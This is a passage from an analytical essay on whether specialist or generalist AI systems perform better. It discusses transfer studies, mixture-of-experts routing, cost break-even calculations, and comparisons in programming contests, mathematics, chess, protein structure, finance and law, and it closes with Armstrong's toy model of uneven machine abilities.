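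Goldblum and colleagues argue that real tasks share structure in this way. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given set of data. At most about one random string in a million has a program at least 21 bits shorter than itself, whereas real data sets can usually be compressed a great deal. To test how far this structure extends, they rearranged tables of data on web clicks and flight delays into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks fitted the correct labels better than random ones, although the tables had no spatial structure. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 also gave higher probability to number sequences with simple formulas, and even untrained models of the same design did the same.

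These results explain how one method can learn many tasks, but they don't prove that it will learn each task as well as a method built for it. Another no free lunch theorem shows that every learner fails at some task where another learner succeeds. But a general procedure can try many learning methods and keep whichever does best on examples held back from training. Goldblum and colleagues found that selecting a method this way reduces accuracy only slightly, even with many candidates.

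The theorem is also about learning methods, whereas specialist and generalist AI systems can use the same method on different data. It therefore doesn't settle whether to train a network on proteins alone or on both proteins and poetry. That depends on how much the two have in common.

### When does pooling pay?

Research on languages offers a way to put numbers on that question. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments with different mixtures of languages. To predict how well a model will handle one language, they count text in other languages as worth a fraction of text in that language. Leaving out their adjustment for repeated text, the idea is

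effective data = own data + τ × other data

Here τ is an exchange rate. If it is 0, other data don't help, and if it is negative, they do harm.

Suppose there are 100 tasks and a specialist trains on one unit of data for its own task. The table compares that unit with the effective data per task of a generalist that covers all 100 tasks. The generalist also has one unit in total in one column, and 100 units in the other because customers for all the tasks pay for it. The values of τ are invented.

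| Exchange rate τ | Generalist with 1 unit in total | Generalist with 100 units in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 5.95 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| −0.005 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

With equal budgets, the specialist easily does better, as Goldfeder and colleagues argue. With pooled budgets, even a small positive exchange rate gives the generalist nearly six times as much effective data, if its network is large enough to use it. A small negative rate halves the effective data. The specialist could also collect more data for its own task, but some tasks have no more to collect, and training on the same data again helps less each time.

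Advocates of breadth often cite computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", his 2019 argument that methods which use growing computing power tend to beat methods which build in human knowledge of a subject. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with him but think the lesson is about the need for human knowledge, not about how narrowly a system should focus. Future developers may need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system will still gain from concentrating on proteins. This distinction is sound, so the lesson supports breadth only indirectly, because methods that need little expert knowledge are easier to apply to many tasks at once and can make use of a pooled budget.

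The measurements by Longpre and colleagues suggest that, for languages, the gains from pooling are real but modest. Adding languages made a model of a given size worse at each one, but less so in larger models. To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32% less text per language. The computing power for training grows with the product of the two,

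1.4 × 2.74 ≈ 3.84

so one broad model needs only about 4% less than four separate models would. The larger model also costs more each time someone uses it. In this case breadth saves text more than computing power, and the saving matters most for languages with little text.

How much one language helps another varies widely. Longpre and colleagues estimated the effect for 1,444 pairs of languages, 80 of them directly. Related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other, while Urdu and Pashto interfered with every language in the study. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B did not predict how much B helped A. These experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems. Two languages also probably have more in common than two arbitrary tasks.

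The same study compared two ways to build a specialist in one language: fine-tuning a general multilingual model, and training a new model from scratch on that language alone. Fine-tuning usually gave the better model when there were less than 144 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, and training from scratch did when there were more than 283 billion. In between, the result depended on the language. So most specialists would do better to start from a general model, though one with enough data can do without it.

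### Transfer between subjects

Mathematics, science and logic puzzles are more like the separate skills in the argument about savants. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, measured transfer between them in a small language model with about 4 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They trained each copy of the model on 5,000 problems from one subject, then tested it on all four subjects. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

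| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on any subject improved maths by 18 to 26 points, but the model became good at logic or puzzles only when it trained on that subject. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned a lot of maths from its original training text, and that any reasoning practice helped it use that knowledge. If so, the maths gains reflect the broad original training more than transfer from the new problems.

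Part of the model's gain in the science column may come from learning to answer in the required form. The test has four options per question, so guessing gives 25%, but the model started at about 10%. After training on maths or logic, it still scored below 25%.

The order of training mattered too. A model that learned science and then maths scored 12.9 points lower on science than one that had learned only science, while a model that learned maths first scored 2.5 points higher. A model trained on maths, science and logic together scored 2.3 points below the specialist in maths, but 1.7 points above the specialist in science and 7.2 points above the specialist in logic. Some negative transfer may therefore come from the training schedule, which a developer can change, rather than from breadth itself.

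Larger models can respond differently to the same training. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, one with 12 billion parameters and the other with 14 billion, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse.

Cheng and colleagues think this kind of training mainly changes which strategies a model prefers. In answers to 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. The model improves on another task if the strategies that training favours also work there, and gets worse if they don't.

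This can hurt a specialist even in its own subject. After maths training, models usually solved more maths problems on the first try, but often fewer when they had 1,024 tries at each. The training had made the usual approaches more reliable and some rare but necessary ones rarer. But on a planning task that the untrained model almost always failed, maths training raised the share it could solve in 1,024 tries from 34% to 51%.

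Transfer between subjects can also come from a teacher model. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), small models learned from a larger model's guidance on their own answers to coding or science questions. They generally became better at maths, although none of the questions were about maths. The choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the questions. Abilities in two subjects can therefore go together in AI models because both came from the same broadly trained teacher.

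### Specialists inside a generalist

Many large language models use a design called mixture-of-experts, which looks like a compromise between breadth and specialisation. In an ordinary network, every token passes through every connection. In a mixture-of-experts network, some layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. The layer then adds up their outputs:

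output = Σ *gᵢ* × *Eᵢ*(*x*)

Here *x* is the token's current representation inside the network, *Eᵢ*(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *gᵢ* is the weight that the router gives it. The sum covers only the chosen experts. If a layer has 64 experts of equal size and the router picks four, each token uses one-sixteenth of the layer's expert parameters. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) cites designs that use only 2 to 15% of their parameters for each input. The network can therefore store a great deal without needing much more computation to run, which reduces one of the main advantages of a small specialist.

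Goldfeder and colleagues take routing as a sign that breadth works only through specialisation. That would be most convincing if each expert handled one subject, such as medicine or law, but the router doesn't divide subjects so neatly. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 text features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and grouped them by meaning. If each expert covered one subject, its features would all fall into one group. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, they fell into 11.3 groups on average, compared with about 16.6 for features assigned at random. Each expert seems to handle a mixture of small, mostly unrelated topics. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites earlier evidence that routing follows human subject areas only weakly.

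Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations. First, topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other. Second, developers usually penalise a router for overusing some experts, so when a training batch covers only a few subjects, the router has to spread each subject over many experts.

Specialisation does appear at a finer level, among the neurons, the small calculating units inside the experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ranked the neurons in six models by how much they contributed to processing text on a subject, then compared the top 6.25% for different samples of text. Two samples from the same subject shared 58 to 74% of these neurons, and samples from different subjects shared 15 to 24%, against about 6% by chance. Only 28 to 40% of a subject's top neurons were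 specific to it, and the rest were also top neurons for at least one other subject. These models therefore have specialised parts, but the parts are scattered across shared experts.

On the definitions used here, a mixture-of-experts model is a generalist, because developers train it as one system to handle many tasks. Its internal division of labour is one reason breadth may reduce performance less than Goldfeder and colleagues expect. Their exception for systems with specialised parts also makes their prediction hard to refute, because if a broad system beats a specialist, they can attribute its success to specialisation inside it.

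### When does a specialist pay for itself?

A specialist doesn't have to be better than a generalist to be worth building, because it may be cheaper to run. Suppose that a company wants an AI system to sort letters from customers, and that a tuned specialist and a generalist would do this equally well. Tuning the specialist costs $50,000. It then costs $0.10 per letter, while the generalist costs $0.50. These prices are invented. The two cost the same in total after *n* letters, where

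50,000 + 0.10*n* = 0.50*n*

so *n* = 50,000 / 0.40 = 125,000. A company with fewer letters should use the generalist, and one with more should tune the specialist.

This assumes constant prices, but the price of AI has been falling quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026, Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Less than 18 months later, another model did it for 0.04 cents a question.

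At that rate, the generalist's price would fall from $0.50 to $0.10 a letter in about seven and a half months. If the specialist still cost $0.10, it would then no longer be cheaper. Until that point it would save an average of about 15 cents a letter instead of 40, so to pay for itself in that time it would have to handle about 337,000 letters, or roughly 1,470 a day.

The average saving is the same at any steady rate of decline, but the time available depends on the rate. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall about 75-fold a year when a performance level is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later. The table shows what these rates would mean for the company and includes a much slower estimate from Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026).

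| Fall in the generalist's price | Time until it reaches $0.10 | Letters per day for the specialist to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold a year | 4.5 months | 2,470 |
| 13-fold a year | 7.5 months | 1,470 |
| 4.7-fold a year | 12.5 months | 890 |
| 2.1-fold a year (Zhu) | 26.5 months | 420 |
| No change | Never | Any number, until the total reaches 125,000 |

Zhu analysed 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for quality. The adjusted prices fell by about half each year, far less than 13-fold. Roodman and Bye track the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks of maths, science and games, while Zhu tracks the whole market. Zhu's estimate also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out benchmarks that models may have seen in training changes the annual rate by two-thirds.

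Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling. Newer models reason at length before they answer, so their token use has grown faster than the price per token has dropped. A company that always moves to the newest model may therefore pay as much per task as before. The falling-price estimates apply to a company that needs a fixed standard of work, as it probably would for sorting letters, and will switch to any cheaper model that meets it.

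The specialist's price can fall too, because chips get cheaper. If both prices fell 13-fold a year, the specialist would always be cheaper, but the gap would shrink so quickly that the company would still need about 880 letters a day to recover the $50,000. To also benefit from better models, the company would have to tune a new specialist, perhaps every year. How often that is worthwhile depends mostly on the cost of tuning. If tuning cost $5,000 instead of $50,000, every figure in the last column of the table would be a tenth as large.

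## Which has done better so far, specialist or generalist AI?

The arguments from principle don't settle which kind of system will win, so direct comparisons matter more. In programming and mathematics, general models have overtaken systems built for the job, though a tuned system has since set a new record in programming. Specialists are still far ahead in chess and in predicting protein structures. The results are closest in company work, where several models tuned in 2026 beat leading general ones, usually at a lower cost.

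Most of these comparisons are hard to interpret because the specialist and the generalist were rarely released in the same month, and general models improve so fast that a few months can decide the result. Most of the tests also come from companies that sell one kind of system, or the tools for building it.

### Programming contests

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for secondary-school students, with six problems worth 100 points each and a limit of 50 submissions per problem. In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its general model o1 with extra training on programming and a hand-built procedure for choosing what to submit. It wrote 10,000 programs for each part of each problem, ran them on test inputs, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and submitted the most promising. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. If it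 had chosen its 50 submissions per problem at random from the programs it wrote, it would have averaged 156 points.

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares this result with that of o3, a later general model, on the same six problems. For o3, the researchers dropped the hand-built procedure, had the model write about 1,000 programs per problem, and submitted the 50 that had used the most computing. o3 scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The table also gives each system's rating on CodeForces, a website that hosts programming contests.

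| System | CodeForces rating | IOI 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (general) | 1673 | Not given |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | Not given |
| o1-ioi, with its selection procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 (general, later) | 2724 | 395.64 |

Specialisation raised o1's rating by 541 points, but only 134 came from extra training and the other 407 came from the procedure for choosing answers. o3 had learned to do some of the checking in that procedure itself. On hard problems, it often wrote a slow, simple program as well as a fast one and compared their outputs.

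The result is weaker evidence for breadth than it looks, because o3 had more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, and OpenAI could presumably have tuned o3 for the contest too. It does show that a specialist's lead can be brief. The next general model, o3, was rated 1,051 points above o1, nearly twice the gain from specialising.

In 2026 a tuned system regained the record. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the chip maker NVIDIA fine-tuned its general model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, on worked solutions to programming problems. During that year's IOI, the model wrote 200 programs for each problem, submitted ten that differed as much as possible, and used the scores to guide the next 200. After four rounds it wrote a final 1,000 and submitted the best ten. It scored 535.4 out of 600, compared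 with 498.27 for the best human contestant and a gold threshold of 361.12. The team kept to the contestants' time and submission limits, but the organisers did not supervise the run, and it used up to 760 of NVIDIA's most powerful chips.

Much of the tuned Nemotron's skill came from GLM-5.2, a general model from China that produced the worked solutions used to train it. On a single attempt at the IOI 2025 problems, GLM-5.2 earned 66.0% of the points, the tuned Nemotron 59.4% and the untuned one 45.5%. Ficek and colleagues give no 2026 score for GLM-5.2 with the same rounds of search, so it's unclear whether tuning was necessary. The special adjustments for the contest don't seem to have mattered much either. Five later runs with the team's standard search procedure scored between 495.0 and 545.8, with an average of 521.72, so the live result could easily have come from the standard procedure.

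The search made a much larger difference. On the 2025 problems, an earlier tuned version of Nemotron-3-Ultra scored 343.9 points after one round and 502.0 after five. For the live contest, the team compressed the model so it could make more attempts. This cut its single-attempt score by 6.6 percentage points but let it generate text 3.7 times as fast.

Tuning helped a much smaller model, Nemotron-3-Nano, the most, raising its single-attempt score from 21.7% to 48.5%, above the untuned Ultra's. Both are mixture-of-experts models, but Nano uses about 3 billion parameters per token and Ultra uses 55 billion. For someone who needs only contest programming, the tuned Nano was the better choice.

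### Mathematics

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in July 2024, specialized in writing proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Together with a second system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad and earned 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours in total.

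A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported 35 points, enough for gold, with general language models that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the time limit. The two approaches overlap somewhat, since Google DeepMind had given its model extra training in mathematical reasoning and a collection of good solutions to learn from.

Since then the comparison has moved to problems that no human had solved. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company said the proof came from a new general-purpose reasoning model that it had been trying on a collection of Erdős problems, not from a system trained specifically for mathematics or built to search through proof strategies. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later reported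 results in fields from group theory to cryptography.

Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* describes an advance in August 2026 by an unreleased research version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are spread out. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), the work took a day and a half and 31 million tokens of output, with Claude coordinating about 60 subagents, or copies of a model that each take on part of the job. Anthropic employees gave Claude non-technical instructions, such as "believe in yourself" after a first run failed.

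In September a group of OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. They found a case in which the solution breaks down. Smithsonian Magazine quotes OpenAI as saying the agents used a next-generation model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading model at the time.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Alpöge also announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University.

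OpenAI says clearly that a general-purpose model found the proof for the Erdős problem. Claude, which is also a general language model, helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but it did not work alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) recounts how Alpöge steered the search, starting with an easier setting and then moving to another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. By his account, Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. Claude may also have had a great deal of mathematical training, but it would still be a general model.

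The process also included a specialist, a proof checker that does one narrow job with almost perfect reliability. That reliability is why mathematicians could accept 17 million lines that nobody had read. AlphaProof relied on the same checker, but since 2024 it has become possible for the system proposing the proofs to be a generalist.

### Chess

Chess programs beat people long before general models existed. IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and a match in 1997. Stockfish, a free program that runs on an ordinary computer, has beaten leading grandmasters since about 2014.

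Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses. According to fungiboletus, a personal website, Stockfish was rated above 3700 in spring 2025, and Magnus Carlsen's record for a human is 2882. The rating formula turns such a gap into an expected score, in which a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

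Carlsen's rating is 818 points below Stockfish's, so his expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^2.045), or about 0.009. That means roughly two draws and no wins in 100 games. The calculation is only a guide, because chess programs mostly earn their ratings against one another, and a 3700 rating among programs may not equal 3700 among people.

General language models are far weaker at chess than Stockfish. In *When Smaller Models Win*, an article on the website of the publisher O'Reilly, Rosenblat (2026) points to the many videos in which ChatGPT and its competitors start making illegal moves a few moves into a game. Newer models may well follow the rules more reliably, but that alone would not make them strong players.

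Rosenblat also trained a small chess model, with 15 million parameters, from scratch on a home computer. It correctly predicted a human player's next move 27% of the time. Rosenblat did not play it against any leading model, and predicting a person's move is a different task from finding the best one, so the result does not show a small model beating a large one, though it is sometimes grouped with cases that do. The experiment is evidence only that narrow models are now cheap to build.

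The best argument for breadth in chess is Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, even though it used a separately trained network for each game. In 2017 it learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one learning method, by playing against itself, and beat the version of Stockfish it faced. Goldfeder and colleagues draw this distinction between a general method and narrow players when they discuss Sutton's bitter lesson. Stockfish now uses a small neural network too and is much stronger than the version AlphaZero beat.

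### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, a contest called CASP has asked research groups to predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences, using proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In 2020 the second version of AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of every other group. The organisers regarded scores above about 90 as comparable with laboratory results.

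There seems to be no published comparison between AlphaFold and a general language model given only a protein's sequence, probably because few researchers would expect the language model to do nearly as well. AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over fifty years, and from large databases of related sequences in different species. Its network also has some geometry built in, such as the fact that rotating a molecule does not change its shape. Text from the internet contains little of this information in a usable form.

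AlphaFold's own history offers less support for narrow systems. The 2020 version handled single proteins, while AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also covers DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. Google DeepMind reported that it was more accurate than specialised tools at predicting how proteins bind to small molecules, how they bind to DNA and RNA, and how antibodies attach to their targets. These tasks all concern molecular structure, and training one model on them together should help because the same physical forces act in each and the data for each are scarce.

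Specialists still lead in chess more likely because general knowledge is of little use for choosing a move than because answers can be checked exactly. A specialist can examine millions of positions a second with simple calculations, while a language model uses billions of calculations to produce a single token. Mathematics has proof checkers and programming contests have automatic tests, yet general models do very well in both. Unlike choosing a chess move, proving a theorem often means combining ideas from distant fields.

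A generalist can also use a specialist as a tool. A language model that can run programs can use Stockfish to choose a chess move or AlphaFold to predict a protein structure, and the user may not notice that another program produced the answer. This doesn't make the language model itself better at chess, but it makes people less likely to turn directly to the system that holds the record on a task.

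### Finance and law

In finance, a generalist model first beat a specialist one in 2023. That March, the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch on about half financial and half general text. GPT-4 came out the same month. When researchers at Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan compared the two later that year, GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of a set of questions on company reports, against 43% for BloombergGPT. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and companies in documents. GPT-4 had no special training in finance, but it was a much stronger model overall.

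The pattern seen with BloombergGPT recurred often enough to make journalists suspicious of such claims. In a Financial Times analysis that Al Bayan published in Arabic on 20 July, Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026) write that when models tuned for medicine, law or education supposedly matched the leading general models, they had usually matched the previous generation. Some of Rosenblat's examples may have the same problem. In one, a research model with 4 billion parameters beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some search benchmarks, but Sonnet 4.5 was nearly a year old when the article appeared.

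Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor use the legal AI company Harvey as a recent example. Harvey worked with Fireworks AI, which sells services for running and tuning models, to improve the open Chinese model Kimi 2.6. The two companies recorded its reasoning on legal tasks, discarded the wrong answers and retrained it on the right ones. Its performance rose by almost 40%, to the level of the leading models, at an eleventh of the cost. But Anthropic had released a new version of its Opus model a few days before the results came out, and that version outperformed the retrained Kimi, though Kimi still cost less.

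Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor think that tuning a model for one firm, instead of a whole profession, might give a more lasting advantage. Their example is the large hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (June 2026) describes six routine jobs, such as deciding whether a news article matters to an investor in US markets. If an article mentioned both a plan to acquire Greenland and new tariffs on China, the firm's investors would focus only on the tariffs.

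Given a plain description of each task, leading versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT agreed with the investors only about half the time. Instructions written by experts raised agreement to around 75%. The best general model, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as GPT 5.5, reached 78.2%, short of the 80% the investors wanted before relying on a system.

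Bridgewater then fine-tuned Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. It started with examples that non-experts had labelled, many of them wrongly. It trained a model on these and sent its own experts only the examples where the model disagreed with the label, since those were either difficult or mislabelled. The final model agreed with the investors on 84.7% of the examples held back from training. It made 29.8% fewer mistakes than GPT 5.5 and cost 13.8 times less to run.

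This is better evidence than most, because the general model was recent and Bridgewater worked hard on its instructions. Newer general models also weren't catching up quickly. GPT 5.4 cost 43% more than GPT 5.2 and was only marginally more accurate. But answers counted as right if they matched what Bridgewater's investors would have said. No general model had seen those investors' past decisions, so the experiment measures the value of both private examples and specialising. To separate the two, Bridgewater would have had to tune a leading general model on the same examples.

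Bridgewater sells investment management rather than AI models, but its partner in the project, Thinking Machines Lab, sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. Bridgewater did the training on Tinker, which is the start-up's current source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026).

### Eight tests from a company that tunes models

The start-up Noeri made a broader claim in November 2026. It starts with an open general model and uses an automated process to improve the training data, the model and the software around it for one use. Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) compares the results with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol on eight benchmarks, most of them made by other companies. The table gives Noeri's best score on each benchmark and the best score from either rival.

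| Benchmark | Noeri | Cost per task | Better rival | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench (finance and law) | 66.0% | $0.13 | Opus 5.5, 55.4% | $0.52 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym (company operations) | 50.4% | $0.02 | Opus 5.5, 35.8% | $0.39 |
| Harvey LAB (law) | 40.5% | $0.92 | Opus 5.5, 18.5% | $6.40 |
| AutomationBench (automating workflows) | 67.8% | $0.49 | Opus 5.5, 56.0% | $0.35 |
| HealthBench Professional (healthcare) | 66.1% | $0.024 | GPT-6.2 Sol, 61.0% | $0.012 |
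| DrugDiscoveryBench (drug discovery) | 75.7% | $0.30 | GPT-6.2 Sol, 75.8% | $0.42 |
| LabBench2 (biology research) | 80.0% | $0.08 | GPT-6.2 Sol, 81.4% | $0.13 |
| MLCR (medical records) | 79.9% | $0.02 | Opus 5.5, 79.9% | $0.15 |

Noeri's systems lead on five benchmarks and are about level on three. The largest lead is in law, where its system completed more than twice as many tasks as Opus 5.5 for a seventh of the price. The 5.1-point lead in healthcare is less certain, because the two scores have standard errors of about 2.4 and 2.6 points. If the scores are independent, the lead is only about one and a half standard errors of the difference. On the two benchmarks where Noeri's best system cost more than its rival, a version that cost less than the rival still scored higher, slightly on one and clearly on the other.

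Noeri chose as rivals the two general models that it says most teams use, rather than the leaders on the GDPx benchmark that month, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Leaving those out matters for the claim about peak performance, but much less for the claim about price, because they would have cost more.

Much of Noeri's result came from the general model it started with. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the open Chinese model that Noeri used for most of its systems, scored 48.7% on PRBench before any tuning, compared with 40.2% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and cost under two cents a task. A tuned version that cost about two cents a task scored 57.4%, and reaching the 66.0% in the table took roughly six times as much computing. Some of the gain therefore came from specialising and some from using more computing on each answer, as it did for o1-ioi.

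Noeri ran these tests itself, and it wants companies to replace the models they rent with ones it tunes. A buyer would want to see the tests repeated independently, with the strongest general models and the buyer's own tasks included.

### Who leads on performance, cost and use?

Almost all of these specialists began as general models. OpenAI tuned o1 for programming, NVIDIA tuned Nemotron, Harvey tuned Kimi, Bridgewater tuned Qwen, and Noeri tuned DeepSeek and Kimi. The exceptions are Stockfish, AlphaFold and BloombergGPT, which soon lost its lead in finance. Most of the contests therefore compare a general model that had extra training with a newer or larger general model that did not. The savant comparison suggests a high skill that developed without broad competence, and among these cases only the chess programs and AlphaFold fit that description well.

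Specialists' lead in peak performance is secure where general knowledge helps little or where the decisive data are private or scarce. Elsewhere, a model tuned for the task tends to lead until the next general model comes out. In programming contests, the lead has passed between specialists and generalists in both directions. In mathematics, none of the 2026 results came from a specialist like AlphaProof.

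Tuned models have a more consistent advantage on cost. Reported savings range from about a quarter to more than ninety per cent of the price per task, and Harvey kept its saving after losing its lead. These figures leave out the cost of tuning, which a company has to recover before prices fall. They also overstate the savings from specialising, because small models are cheap even without tuning. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, says that cheaper general models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less.

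Rewriting a model's instructions can save money without any training. Nambiar's *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost* (2026) describes a test on a banking benchmark that tailored the instructions to each model's typical mistakes and, in one version, passed difficult cases to a larger model. The costs exclude the developer's time, and the method works only if someone can tell which attempts succeeded. *Small but mighty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm CMS on the Financial Times analysis, also describes using software to look up a company's own documents and add them to each request. CMS considers this effective at a smaller scale but less powerful than changing the model itself.

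Use is the hardest to judge, because nobody seems to count tuned models separately. General models reach by far the most people, but companies are not settling on one. International Business Times' *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (2026) cites a survey in which organisations relied on seven AI models on average, and 52% combined several in one process. The survey comes from F5, which sells software for managing traffic between applications and AI models. The seven models could also all be generalists. One investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' requests, but this forecast is more about who owns the models than how specialised they are.

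Several results would change this picture. If a general model matched Stockfish or AlphaFold without using them or similar programs, narrow systems would lose their clearest cases. If a leading model agreed with Bridgewater's investors 85% of the time after reading a few hundred of their past decisions, tuning's only remaining advantage would be price. A specialist trained from scratch that solved open problems in mathematics beyond the reach of Claude and OpenAI's models would be strong evidence for specialists, because general models now lead that field. The simplest test would be to repeat Bridgewater's comparison with each new general model for two or three years. So far there is only one result for its tuned model, against models that are now at least six months old.

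## Where does the comparison between people and AI systems break down?

In 2014, when programs could win at chess or at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but none could do both, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, questioned whether conclusions about human minds apply to machines. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* and the discussion below it, he called human *g* a misnomer for a correlation between specialised abilities, which "need not exist for AIs". He still thought general AI was possible, but suspected that it might be much harder to build than people assumed, and that a machine with very uneven abilities might become powerful first.

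### Three machines of equal cost

In Armstrong's toy model, an AI's power is the product of its three abilities. He used the model to compare three machines that take the same effort to build.

| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

Multiplying the abilities favours balance. Five more points of spatial ability would double the last machine's power to 5,000, while five more points of social ability would add only 5%. The lopsided machine comes out ahead because Armstrong supposes that those five spatial points are very hard to add. He suggests, without evidence for either possibility, that adding spatial ability to a socially gifted mind might upset a delicate balance, or that a machine might improve itself more easily in a narrow field.

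The model also depends on specialists working badly together. If a (100, 5, 5) machine and a (5, 100, 5) machine combined their strengths perfectly, the pair would have abilities of (100, 100, 5) and a power of 50,000. Armstrong assumes they would reach only (21, 21, 5), for a power of 2,205, which is less than either machine has alone.

The computer engineer Wei Dai replied that humans learned chemical engineering, programming and hundreds of other trades before evolution produced a species specialised in any of them. He asked how that could happen unless making a general intelligence and letting it specialise is one of the best ways to get a job done. Armstrong answered that most animal intelligence is extremely specialised, and that humans are poor generalists by any standard not based on humans. He thought that a little understanding and planning achieves a lot, especially when each generation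 builds on the last.

Dai's argument is better evidence about which kind of mind appears first than about which kind does a job best. Chemical engineering is less than 200 years old, so no species has had time to evolve for it, but a company that wants a program only for chemical engineering doesn't have to wait for evolution. Still, the route Dai describes resembles fine-tuning, since nearly all the tuned systems that did well on company work in 2026 began as general models.

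Evolution is also an unreliable guide to how AI systems develop. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, calls it a "very bad reference class" for AI training. Evolution takes one small step per generation, and each animal starts learning from scratch, whereas AI developers continuously adjust a single network that keeps what it has learned. Pope is arguing against the prediction that AI abilities will jump suddenly, as human abilities did once culture let people build on earlier generations' progress. The same difference weakens Dai's argument, because much of the human ability to take up new trades comes from culture rather than from the design of the brain.

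### The two inferences, step by step

The argument from the general factor to generalist AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People who do well at one mental task tend to do well at others.
2. They do so because all the tasks draw on one shared capacity.
3. AI systems have a shared capacity too, and more of it makes them better at everything.
4. So the best system at any particular task will be a broadly capable one.

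The correlations between people's scores on different mental tests are well established, but their cause is much less certain. A single general ability would explain them, and so would tests that draw on some of the same mental processes, or abilities that help each other grow. If either of the last two explanations is right, there may be no single human capacity for AI developers to imitate and enlarge.

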